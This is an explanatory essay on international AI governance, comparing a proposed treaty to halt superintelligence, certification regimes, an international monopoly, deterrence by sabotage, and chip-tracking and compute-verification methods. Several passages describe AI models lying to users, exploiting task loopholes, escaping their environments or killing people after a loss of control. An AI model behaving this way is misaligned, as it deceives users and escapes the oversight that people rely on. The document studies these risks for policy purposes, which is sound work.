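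Governments could avoid a shallow start by beginning with a few states that want strict rules and admitting others only on those terms. The founders would agree on the difficult duties before reluctant states could vote on them. In a broad agreement, the least willing members may be able to block every later attempt to strengthen the rules, especially if decisions require consensus. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might start alone while wider talks continue, and that other governments might be more willing to agree if they expected it to do so. Allies could also apply stricter rules among themselves on top of a global minimum.

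A small group would have less legitimacy, and its rules would not bind outsiders until they joined. How much this matters depends on who is outside. If the founders included every country able to build the most dangerous systems, a small and deep agreement could reduce the risk considerably. A group without China would again have to rely on the chip controls.

A limited agreement could prepare for a stricter one even if it changed little behaviour at first, provided it produced what the later regime would need. The clearest example is a chip registry, which both proposals include, at least as an option. Inspectors could hardly enforce a limit on training without knowing who had the chips. Certification would give inspectors less useful practice, because its auditors would learn to judge laws and regulators, and those who did monitor companies directly would mostly work in countries without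 leading AI developers.

The remaining difficulty is that strict inspections take time to develop. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model inspection agreement came about thirteen years after its founding. He expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 3% without an agreement and 1% under an imperfect one, the risk over thirteen years of waiting for stricter inspections is about 33% without the agreement and 12% with it. A government would have good reason to prefer the agreement. Those who think even one failure is too many reply that partial measures are too weak to accept, and they would not consider a 12% risk of catastrophe a success.

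## The case that even one failure is too many

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four MIRI researchers, would not accept a 12% risk of catastrophe. It argues that accepting even a 10% risk of human extinction would be far out of line with how governments treat other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

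The MIRI team writes that the building of a superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and considers one built by an outsider as dangerous as a full-scale thermonuclear war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but it would not meet a standard of zero failures, because India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving.

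### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would threaten everybody, whichever country built it. An automated training process produces a modern AI model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and no engineer can give the model a particular goal by editing those numbers. Developers have tried and failed to stop their models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in the tasks they are given. The MIRI team expects much harder problems in more capable systems. An AI that outperformed people at everything might kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

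The harm would also be permanent. The team thinks humanity could probably survive even a terrible war or engineered disease that AI had helped to cause, but not the loss of control to a superintelligence, which would leave nobody to punish the violator or improve the rules.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) reach a related conclusion without assuming that the AI escapes control. States often keep agreements because each can retaliate later if the other cheats. With advanced AI, a single violation might make the violator too powerful to retaliate against, so this kind of agreement could fail.

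Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so a developer could cross the danger line by accident. The MIRI draft therefore bans work that brings superintelligence materially closer, as well as building it. The draft is also meant to stop development well before the danger line, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

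Finally, the halt has to cover every country. The team estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The first step is the most disputed. In the 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. But the case for a very low failure rate holds across a wide range of estimates of the danger. Keeping the risk of catastrophe over 30 years to 1% means allowing only about one catastrophe every 3,000 years. Even if just one superintelligence project in ten ended in catastrophe, the regime could let through only about one project every 300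 years. The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that any agreement could meet this standard.

### What the draft agreement would do

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which would act only when both countries agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could tighten a limit immediately if waiting were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would allow the rules to be updated as the technology changes, without diplomats having to renegotiate them.

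The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. In 2023, Trager and colleagues had suggested requiring developers to get a licence above about the same number. The MIRI team chose a limit slightly below the scale of the strongest models of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about three times the limit. The team believed that models trained under the limit with the algorithms of the time would be safe, and wanted a margin in case the algorithms improved.

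A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to disclose its code and data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written permission. By watching these runs, the technical body would also learn whether smaller models were becoming dangerous. Runs below 10^22 would need no approval.

A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the main limit, and developers had published many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, but the limit on further training would stop developers from using one as the base for a much more powerful model.

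The chip rules are meant to make the training limits enforceable. Within 120 days, governments would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. H100s are NVIDIA AI chips, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Somebody with a small hidden set could therefore train a modest model but would struggle to train a forbidden one. The team admits that such small groups of chips would be difficult to find.

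Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre to prevent a secret supply. The council could also cap annual production so that no country built up a stockpile before leaving the regime. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's approval even between members, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would weaken the limit on computing. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. A more efficient chip uses less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data centre harder to find. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Research on specific uses, such as drug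 discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

If a state ignored all this, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that was necessary and proportionate, and the council would review each one. The same measures would apply to states that never joined. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and it could still face attack if it later worked towards superintelligence.

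The draft is weakest at constraining its two leading members, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the council's unanimous approval, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence, whistleblowers (whom members would offer asylum) and the threat of force. But both countries have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre in either could start a nuclear war. The MIRI team mentions stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft.

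### Why this case is also a comparison

The MIRI team wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and the team was no more hopeful in a version of the paper for a 2026 conference. In the meantime, it suggests building up to the agreement in stages.

The team claimed that the agreement would be technically sufficient, but it was assuming the technology of late 2025, when it thought that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence. If later models could do much of the research themselves, inspectors would have to check how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would be far more intrusive. A new method that needed little computing power could make monitoring chips useless.

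The team accepts some extra risk so that people can keep using existing AI models considered safe. If governments destroyed all AI chips and dismantled the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The draft leaves the chips in place, which shortens that time, and the team relies on monitoring and enforcement to compensate.

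If the agreement starts to fail, leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds a superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building one themselves.

Suppose a government discovers a secret foreign project that it may not be able to stop. It thinks the project has a 20% chance of producing a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence built this way would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Staying in the agreement then carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that leaving would certainly lead the government to build its own superintelligence. It should stay if it thinks its own project has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, but leaving looks safer if it trusts its engineers enough to put that chance at 5%. Fear of what a rival would do with a superintelligence it could control would add to the pressure to leave.

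In this example, a government convinced that every superintelligence would be fatal would always stay in the agreement, because leaving would mean certain disaster. The agreement is therefore most stable among governments that accept the MIRI team's most pessimistic view, and less stable among those that think the danger is serious but that they could manage it better than anyone else.

The principle that even one failure is too many cannot mean rejecting every agreement that might fail, because the MIRI agreement might fail too. The MIRI team defends its agreement because it considers racing more dangerous. It even says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though that might not be enough. It disagrees with supporters of a limited agreement mostly about how much protection partial measures would give.

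### An international monopoly

To enforce a limit on training, governments have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work in many countries. They could avoid much of this by allowing only one international organisation to develop the most advanced AI, an arrangement Emery-Xu and colleagues call an International Monopoly.

The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US government in 1946. The report concluded that inspections could not provide security while rival nations ran their own nuclear programmes, partly because endless arguments over acceptable uses would make the system fail. It proposed that an international body control all uranium and thorium, including the mines. Governments never adopted the plan.

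An AI monopoly would probably control the supply of advanced chips and might keep its training methods secret. States could still write code and analyze data themselves. Inspectors would check that nobody else had the means to build advanced AI, without needing to examine every country's training runs. If larger projects kept gaining an advantage over smaller ones, the monopoly's lead might also discourage rivals from trying. But if a much weaker AI could design a biological weapon, that lead would be little help, and governments would need checks around the world anyway.

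The organisation might seize power, or a group of states might capture it and shut everybody else out. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries in particular to distrust it. One safeguard would be to require digital keys from several major powers before any large training run could start. A cruder one would be to put the data centres where any major power could destroy them.

A monopoly would not resolve one of the MIRI team's main worries, because a single careful developer could still lose control of its system. The team says nobody, including any international body, knows how to make a superintelligence safe, but it lists a globally monitored development project among the conditions that might one day justify lifting its ban. On this view, a joint project should wait until researchers have a long record of solving the safety problem.

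Emery-Xu and colleagues see a danger in limits such as MIRI's. A cap could keep some competitors from falling behind, leaving more of them within reach of a breakthrough and tempted to cheat. They also found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology when they had no substitute for it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues did not conclude that a monopoly was therefore the best choice. They thought the easiest regime to establish would resemble nuclear non-proliferation, with a few powers keeping the technology, agreeing on how to use it and denying it to others. This would reduce the number of competitors but might not be enough if those few still gained by taking dangerous risks, and nobody knew whether they would. Limits on training depended on unproven verification methods and on how much scrutiny the great powers would tolerate. A monopoly depended on whether AI development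 would naturally concentrate in a few hands and whether states would trust the organisation in charge. The researchers therefore said it was too early to tell which of the three was most feasible, although tracking chips would help all three.

The MIRI team would reply that governments cannot safely wait for this uncertainty to clear up, because by the time they know which regime they need, somebody may already have trained the dangerous system.

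### Surveillance, concentrated power and lost benefits

Strict control of AI could give governments tools for oppression. The MIRI agreement would concentrate computing power in monitored places and track where certain researchers worked. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while the major AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. The team also suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build a superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

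The MIRI team replies that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. The team also notes that governments already carry out surveillance, inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. It proposes to limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and having several countries oversee them. It defends the research ban partly because, without it, better algorithms could eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and the team thinks monitoring those would be wrong.

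This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close. If it turns out to be impossible or many decades away, people would live under the new controls and get little protection in return. The fact that governments already have similar powers also does not show that they use them well. A halt might last for decades, long enough for a well-intentioned government to be replaced by one that wanted to track scientists for other reasons.

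Power would also become more concentrated among states. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement for everyone between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. The council's existing members would decide whether to admit more countries. The team argues that a small council is faster and reflects who leads in AI. A country outside it would have to trust the United States and China not to use the rules to protect their own lead.

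The team lists lost benefits among the drawbacks of its plan, along with losses to industry and financial markets. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the main training limit. These exceptions would preserve much of the value of specialised systems. They would not help if the greatest advances in medicine required a more capable general-purpose AI, which the agreement exists to prevent.

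Another possibility is to let development continue and build better defences. The team doubts these would be ready in time. Governments might eventually protect every important computer network, for example, but attackers could have capable AI first. There might never be an affordable defence against some weapons, possibly including biological ones.

### Enforcement inside China

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a similar halt in *A Narrow Path*. Its first phase would stop work on the most powerful models for 20 years. It would also ban AIs that improve other AIs and systems that can escape the environments they run in, and require licences for models above a certain size. Independent national regulators would enforce the rules alongside an international treaty, and could shut down projects, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies.

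This plan fits China's political system badly. A regulator in a one-party state cannot count on independence from political leaders. Local officials could also protect an AI company that brought growth and prestige to their region. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. Enforcement improved only after the central government sent inspectors who bypassed local officials.

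A treaty could ask for competent regulators whose work outsiders can check, without insisting that they be independent. China already does something like this for civil nuclear power, where regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party but international inspectors also visit the country. For AI, inspectors might have to check every stage from chip factories to cloud providers, because local interests could interfere at any of them.

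The MIRI agreement depends less on independent regulators, since American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve medium-sized training runs in person. Its research ban relies on them more, because each government would set up its own agency to warn and punish researchers. Foreign officials would also find a small team with ordinary computers much harder to monitor than a data centre.

Even a government that enforced the rules honestly might change its mind about cooperating. China has a reason to cooperate while it needs foreign chips, but that reason weakens as its own chip industry improves. The United States may be harder to persuade than China because it depends less on others for AI and would have to give up its lead. The MIRI team counts the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of its proposed agreement.

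## The case against relying on an international agreement

Supporters of a limited agreement and supporters of a halt both want governments to agree on rules before the most dangerous systems exist. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, considers this nearly impossible. He points to the naval arms race that continued for four years after the First World War, despite its great expense and good arguments for ending it. The powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need of more ships. Leicht expects AI agreements to come about the same way, so he wants researchers to prepare for the moment when governments suddenly need an agreement.

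### Why governments might not sign in time

Leicht argues that no major AI power has much to gain from terms that its rivals would accept. An agreement without the United States would achieve little, because American companies build most frontier models and the country controls much of the chip supply. But the United States needs little from other countries, since Americans could change how companies develop AI mostly through their own federal and state institutions. A Chinese proposal would make Washington suspicious of every country that supported it, so smaller AI powers would hesitate to do so for fear of losing access to American chips and models. They also have little leverage of their own, and the leading powers may see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up.

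Checking compliance would also create a security risk for both great powers, since outsiders might need access to model weights or training methods. Leicht says successful agreements on civil technology have avoided sharing security secrets. This is a bigger problem for the proposals from Belfield and the MIRI team than for Trager's certification plan, which keeps international inspectors out of companies.

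Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites the reaction to an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the first tier unlimited access to the best chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split the European Union between tiers. Leicht argues that these governments would have bargained hard over their places if they had thought advanced chips vital to their security, but they reacted weakly.

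Governments' views will probably change during any long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject. Once AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over, reopened compromises that specialists had reached, and almost let the law fail. A treaty that took years to negotiate could go through several such changes.

Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements, made in a hurry after something has gone wrong. The trigger might be a cyberattack, an engineered disease, the spread of powerful AI to a rogue state, an arms race that its leaders can no longer sustain, or mass migration after an economic shock. His best example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country. China and Russia supported it and Iran mostly complied, though it did not last. He warns against repeating the Treaty of Versailles, where angry politicians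 ignored their experts. To avoid this, he wants more AI expertise in countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He also wants short proposals, in separable parts, that leaders could adopt quickly in a crisis.

This is sensible preparation for harms that build up slowly. For catastrophic harms, it works only if the world survives the event that persuades governments to act. Leicht imagines governments reacting to superintelligence reaching rogue actors, which could happen only after somebody had built a superintelligence without losing control of it. If one in five of the events alarming enough to produce an agreement were itself a catastrophe, a purely reactive approach would be too late one time in five, however good the agreement, because the catastrophe would happen before the regime existed.

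Leaders could adopt a prepared text overnight, but setting up a chip registry and training inspectors would take longer, so even a government that accepts Leicht's forecast has reason to start on both beforehand.

### Whether anyone gains from racing

Leicht's argument about incentives depends on what governments believe they would gain by going ahead alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that governments would gain much less than they think. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Advocates of racing expect AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.

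Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two states and revise the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The numbers below are one state's payoffs.

| | Both refrain | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
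| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and end up worse off than if neither had.

The first revision reflects the risks of racing to develop AI. A race leaves less time for safety research at each level of AI ability. It also makes tests for dangerous abilities less useful, because the results matter little to a developer that won't stop whatever they show. A race could also start a war. For instance, if AI helped one state find another's nuclear submarines, the threatened state might put its missiles on hair-trigger alert.

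The next revision reflects doubts that the leading state could dominate its rivals. It might need a large lead to do so, and rivals could stay close by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. If the leader's AI began improving itself very quickly, the lead would grow, but so would the risk that nobody would control the AI.

These two revisions are not enough to make restraint the better choice. In the third row, a state still does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival refrains. Restraint can be the better choice only in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of cooperation and of deterrence. With those payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. They warn that only the order of the payoffs means much, so the one-in-three threshold is an illustration.

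The argument is therefore better at showing that states should want an agreement than that they can get one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say their paper does not assess how likely cooperation is, but they do offer evidence against assuming that a rival will race regardless. In 2025, governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. A government that starts racing because it assumes its rival already is may cause a race that would not otherwise have happened.

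*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a follow-up by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung with Matthew Rendall, still finds no sign that China is bent on racing to superintelligence and says the United States should avoid provoking it. The paper also quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that Leicht was right about the politics even if racing is a mistake.

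### Why nuclear-style control may not fit AI

Other critics think governments have been copying the wrong institutions. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, so states that export nuclear materials can limit who gets them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest because their supply chain is narrow. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own.

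The article also argues that even a crude, old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A state that cannot get the best model can get much of the benefit from a slightly weaker one. If freely available models are good enough for intelligence work, logistics and autonomous weapons, controlling a few leading companies will not prevent most of the uses that worry governments.

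Inspection is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. In the Chatham House commentary *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that weapons materials have measurable signatures, so inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. Software has no comparable signature for inspectors to detect.

These critics want international rules, but they object mainly to proposals for an IAEA for AI. AI Frontiers recommends as models bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, from which Trager and his colleagues also borrowed. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages, as regulators do with medicines, and setting up an expert body like the UN's climate panel. They also like how the International Telecommunication Union regularly revises its radio rules, which would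 suit a fast-changing technology.

The differences between AI and nuclear technology show that strict control of AI would be difficult, but it may still be necessary, because a technology that is both catastrophic and easy to copy would be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The need for control therefore depends largely on how dangerous AI is, and the critics' judgements about that may not last. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but dismisses the concept as ambiguous and unproven.

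The comparison also works better for building new models than for controlling existing ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that frontier developers may continue to need large groups of chips, which are fairly easy to monitor.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear weapons policy a "satisfactory template" for military AI. The paper draws on the history of deterrence and arms control between rivals that already had nuclear weapons. Their agreements did not depend on denying anyone a scarce material, so it matters less that AI has no equivalent to uranium.

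### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies could concentrate on withstanding the misuse of powerful models if those models will spread whatever governments do. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies to keep powerful models in few hands become harder to enforce as the cost of building such models falls. These policies also make society brittle. A single leak can defeat security that depends on nobody else having a model, and if most businesses rely on the same few suppliers, one flaw can affect them all. They would rather strengthen defenses where an attack would do damage, such as in computer networks and public health systems. Many of these measures would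 be worthwhile even if AI never became very dangerous.

Strengthening defenses is the most direct answer to the single-failure problem, because it aims to make each failure survivable. A stolen model that finds software weaknesses is much less dangerous if defenders have already used a similar model to fix them.

But defence may lag behind attack. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent biological weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A software company can send out a fix within days, but hospitals and power stations may take much longer to install it. Vaccines normally take longer still to develop, test and distribute. Even with efforts to build resilience,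 a first attack could therefore succeed before the defence was ready.

Suppose a leading company builds a model that can design a dangerous virus. A similar model becomes freely available one year later, but adequate defences are ready only after three, so the world is exposed for two years. If controls on chips and models delay the spread by another two years, the defences are ready in time, even though the controls eventually fail. AI Frontiers similarly describes export controls as a way for the controlling country to gain time, which it must then use well. Resilience may therefore need some non-proliferation, at least for the weapons that take longest to defend against.

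Loss of control is a harder case. More secure networks would hinder an escaped AI, but defenders could not count on them to stop a system that outperformed people at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is coming, so their dispute with the MIRI team is largely about how capable AI will become.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) take superintelligence seriously but expect threats to restrain states sooner than a treaty would. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the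 other could still retaliate.

A formal model explains why retaliation alone might not prevent an AI race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike pays only if victory is worth more than a certain amount:

(cost of attacking + chance that the strike fails × cost of nuclear war) ÷ chance that the strike succeeds

Suppose that a state loses 10 units by attacking and another 100 if nuclear war follows. A first strike with a 90% chance of destroying the enemy's weapons makes sense if victory is worth more than about 22 units. At 10%, victory must be worth more than 1,000, so the attacker is much better off waiting. But in the model's AI race, waiting is dangerous because the state that comes second loses nearly everything. Both states also suffer if the leader loses control of its AI. Fear of catastrophe therefore gives neither side enough reason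 to hold back.

The threat of sabotage is meant to give states the missing reason to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and because most companies have poor security. A worried state could begin with spying and cyberattacks and move on to physical attacks only if those failed. Each step would warn the rival that worse might follow.

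Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the deterrence argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the threatened state. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how uncertain the outcome is even if each step is more likely than not.

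### Knowing when to strike

Deterrence requires each side to know roughly how advanced the other's AI is. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. He argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less hardware than they expected. Progress might also come in sudden jumps, at any of a dozen or more laboratories. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (Modern War Institute) questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

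A state might miss a real superintelligence project until it was too late. It might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid to dominate the world, and attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 ambiguous signals appear over a decade and that a government has a 5% chance of wrongly attacking in response to each one. The chance of at least one needless attack would be 64%. If one attack in ten led to a major war, the risk of such a war over the decade would be about 10%, even if nobody had tried to build a superintelligence.

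It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, argues that the red lines are vague and hard to monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when AIs do AI research with no human involvement. But AI systems already help with research, and their share of it can grow gradually. Delaney notes that a state could therefore advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it corresponds to the danger it is supposed to prevent.

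Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact thresholds for retaliation. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. They add that most forecasts have recursive self-improvement taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. In Arnold's worst case, the jump happens within days or even minutes, and no threat of this kind would help.

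Escalation is the most serious worry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies will probably improve their security, perhaps with AI's help. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, also doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. A state that loses its AI programme to sabotage is hardly worse off than one that gives it up, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

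Supporters of deterrence also argue that most of the dangers critics describe would exist in any race to superintelligence. States would spy on each other and consider attacks even without a theory of deterrence, and agreed warnings and gradual steps would at least make mistakes less likely. This is a fair reason to prefer deterrence to an uncontrolled race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to an agreement, which could give governments better information before they had to decide whether to attack.

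MAIM replaces an international regime with national spies and armed forces, but missing a single project could still be fatal. It also adds the risk that one mistaken attack starts a nuclear war. And it would not last indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving saboteurs without an obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that MAIM will hold the situation for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

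They expect that to include verification and enforceable agreements, which wary states might accept more readily once each could threaten the other's projects. Until then, rivals would have to rely on being able to see into each other's projects and damage them. Delaney says that people who favour MAIM might therefore even oppose the highest level of security at AI companies. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal a model. Inspections could let rivals check on each other without making theft easier, and Delaney recommends research into verification whether or not one favours MAIM.

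## Whether a violation could be detected and stopped in time

An agreement and a threat of sabotage both depend on somebody noticing a forbidden project early enough to stop it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks for governments: keeping newly made AI chips from disappearing, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that supervised chips do only permitted work. If the agreement also restricts research, as the MIRI draft does, governments also have to check whether people are still developing better algorithms elsewhere.

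### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these factories could record each chip and track it to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at splitting a training run across several sites.

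Records are less complete for chips that manufacturers have already sold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to tell which building they are in, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, one per cent of which would be enough for a 10,000-chip data centre.

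Satellites can find a data centre of that size. It draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site a tenth as large can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. In the one small test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Images can also help check companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies.

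Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. It put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they thought the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than those in the published research.

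Chips could also help prove where they are. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay sets a limit on the distance between them. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light can travel only 3,000 kilometres, there and back, in that time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this check as highly effective and not invasive, though export officials do not use it yet. The check works only if each chip can keep its digital key secret, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. It also cannot locate older chips that never answer.

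Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to check that none are removed. But they need the host's permission and must know which building to visit.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering users' questions with an existing model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to do this.

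The most revealing checks would use security features inside the AI chips, with each chip signing a record of the model, code and data it had used. But the inspectors would be relying on a device held by the operator they were checking, and chip security has a poor history. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's versions of this technology. Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

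Separate devices could instead record the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for one. Inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

The remaining option combines power sensors with spot checks. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers they trust and compare the results. If an operator had falsified 5% of the pieces, inspectors who repeated 100 of them would have a 99% chance of finding at least one falsified piece. Spot checks cannot reveal work that the operator never declared, so the sensors would show whether the chips had used more power than the declared work required. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates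 an upper limit on how much hidden computing could have occurred, given a power record.

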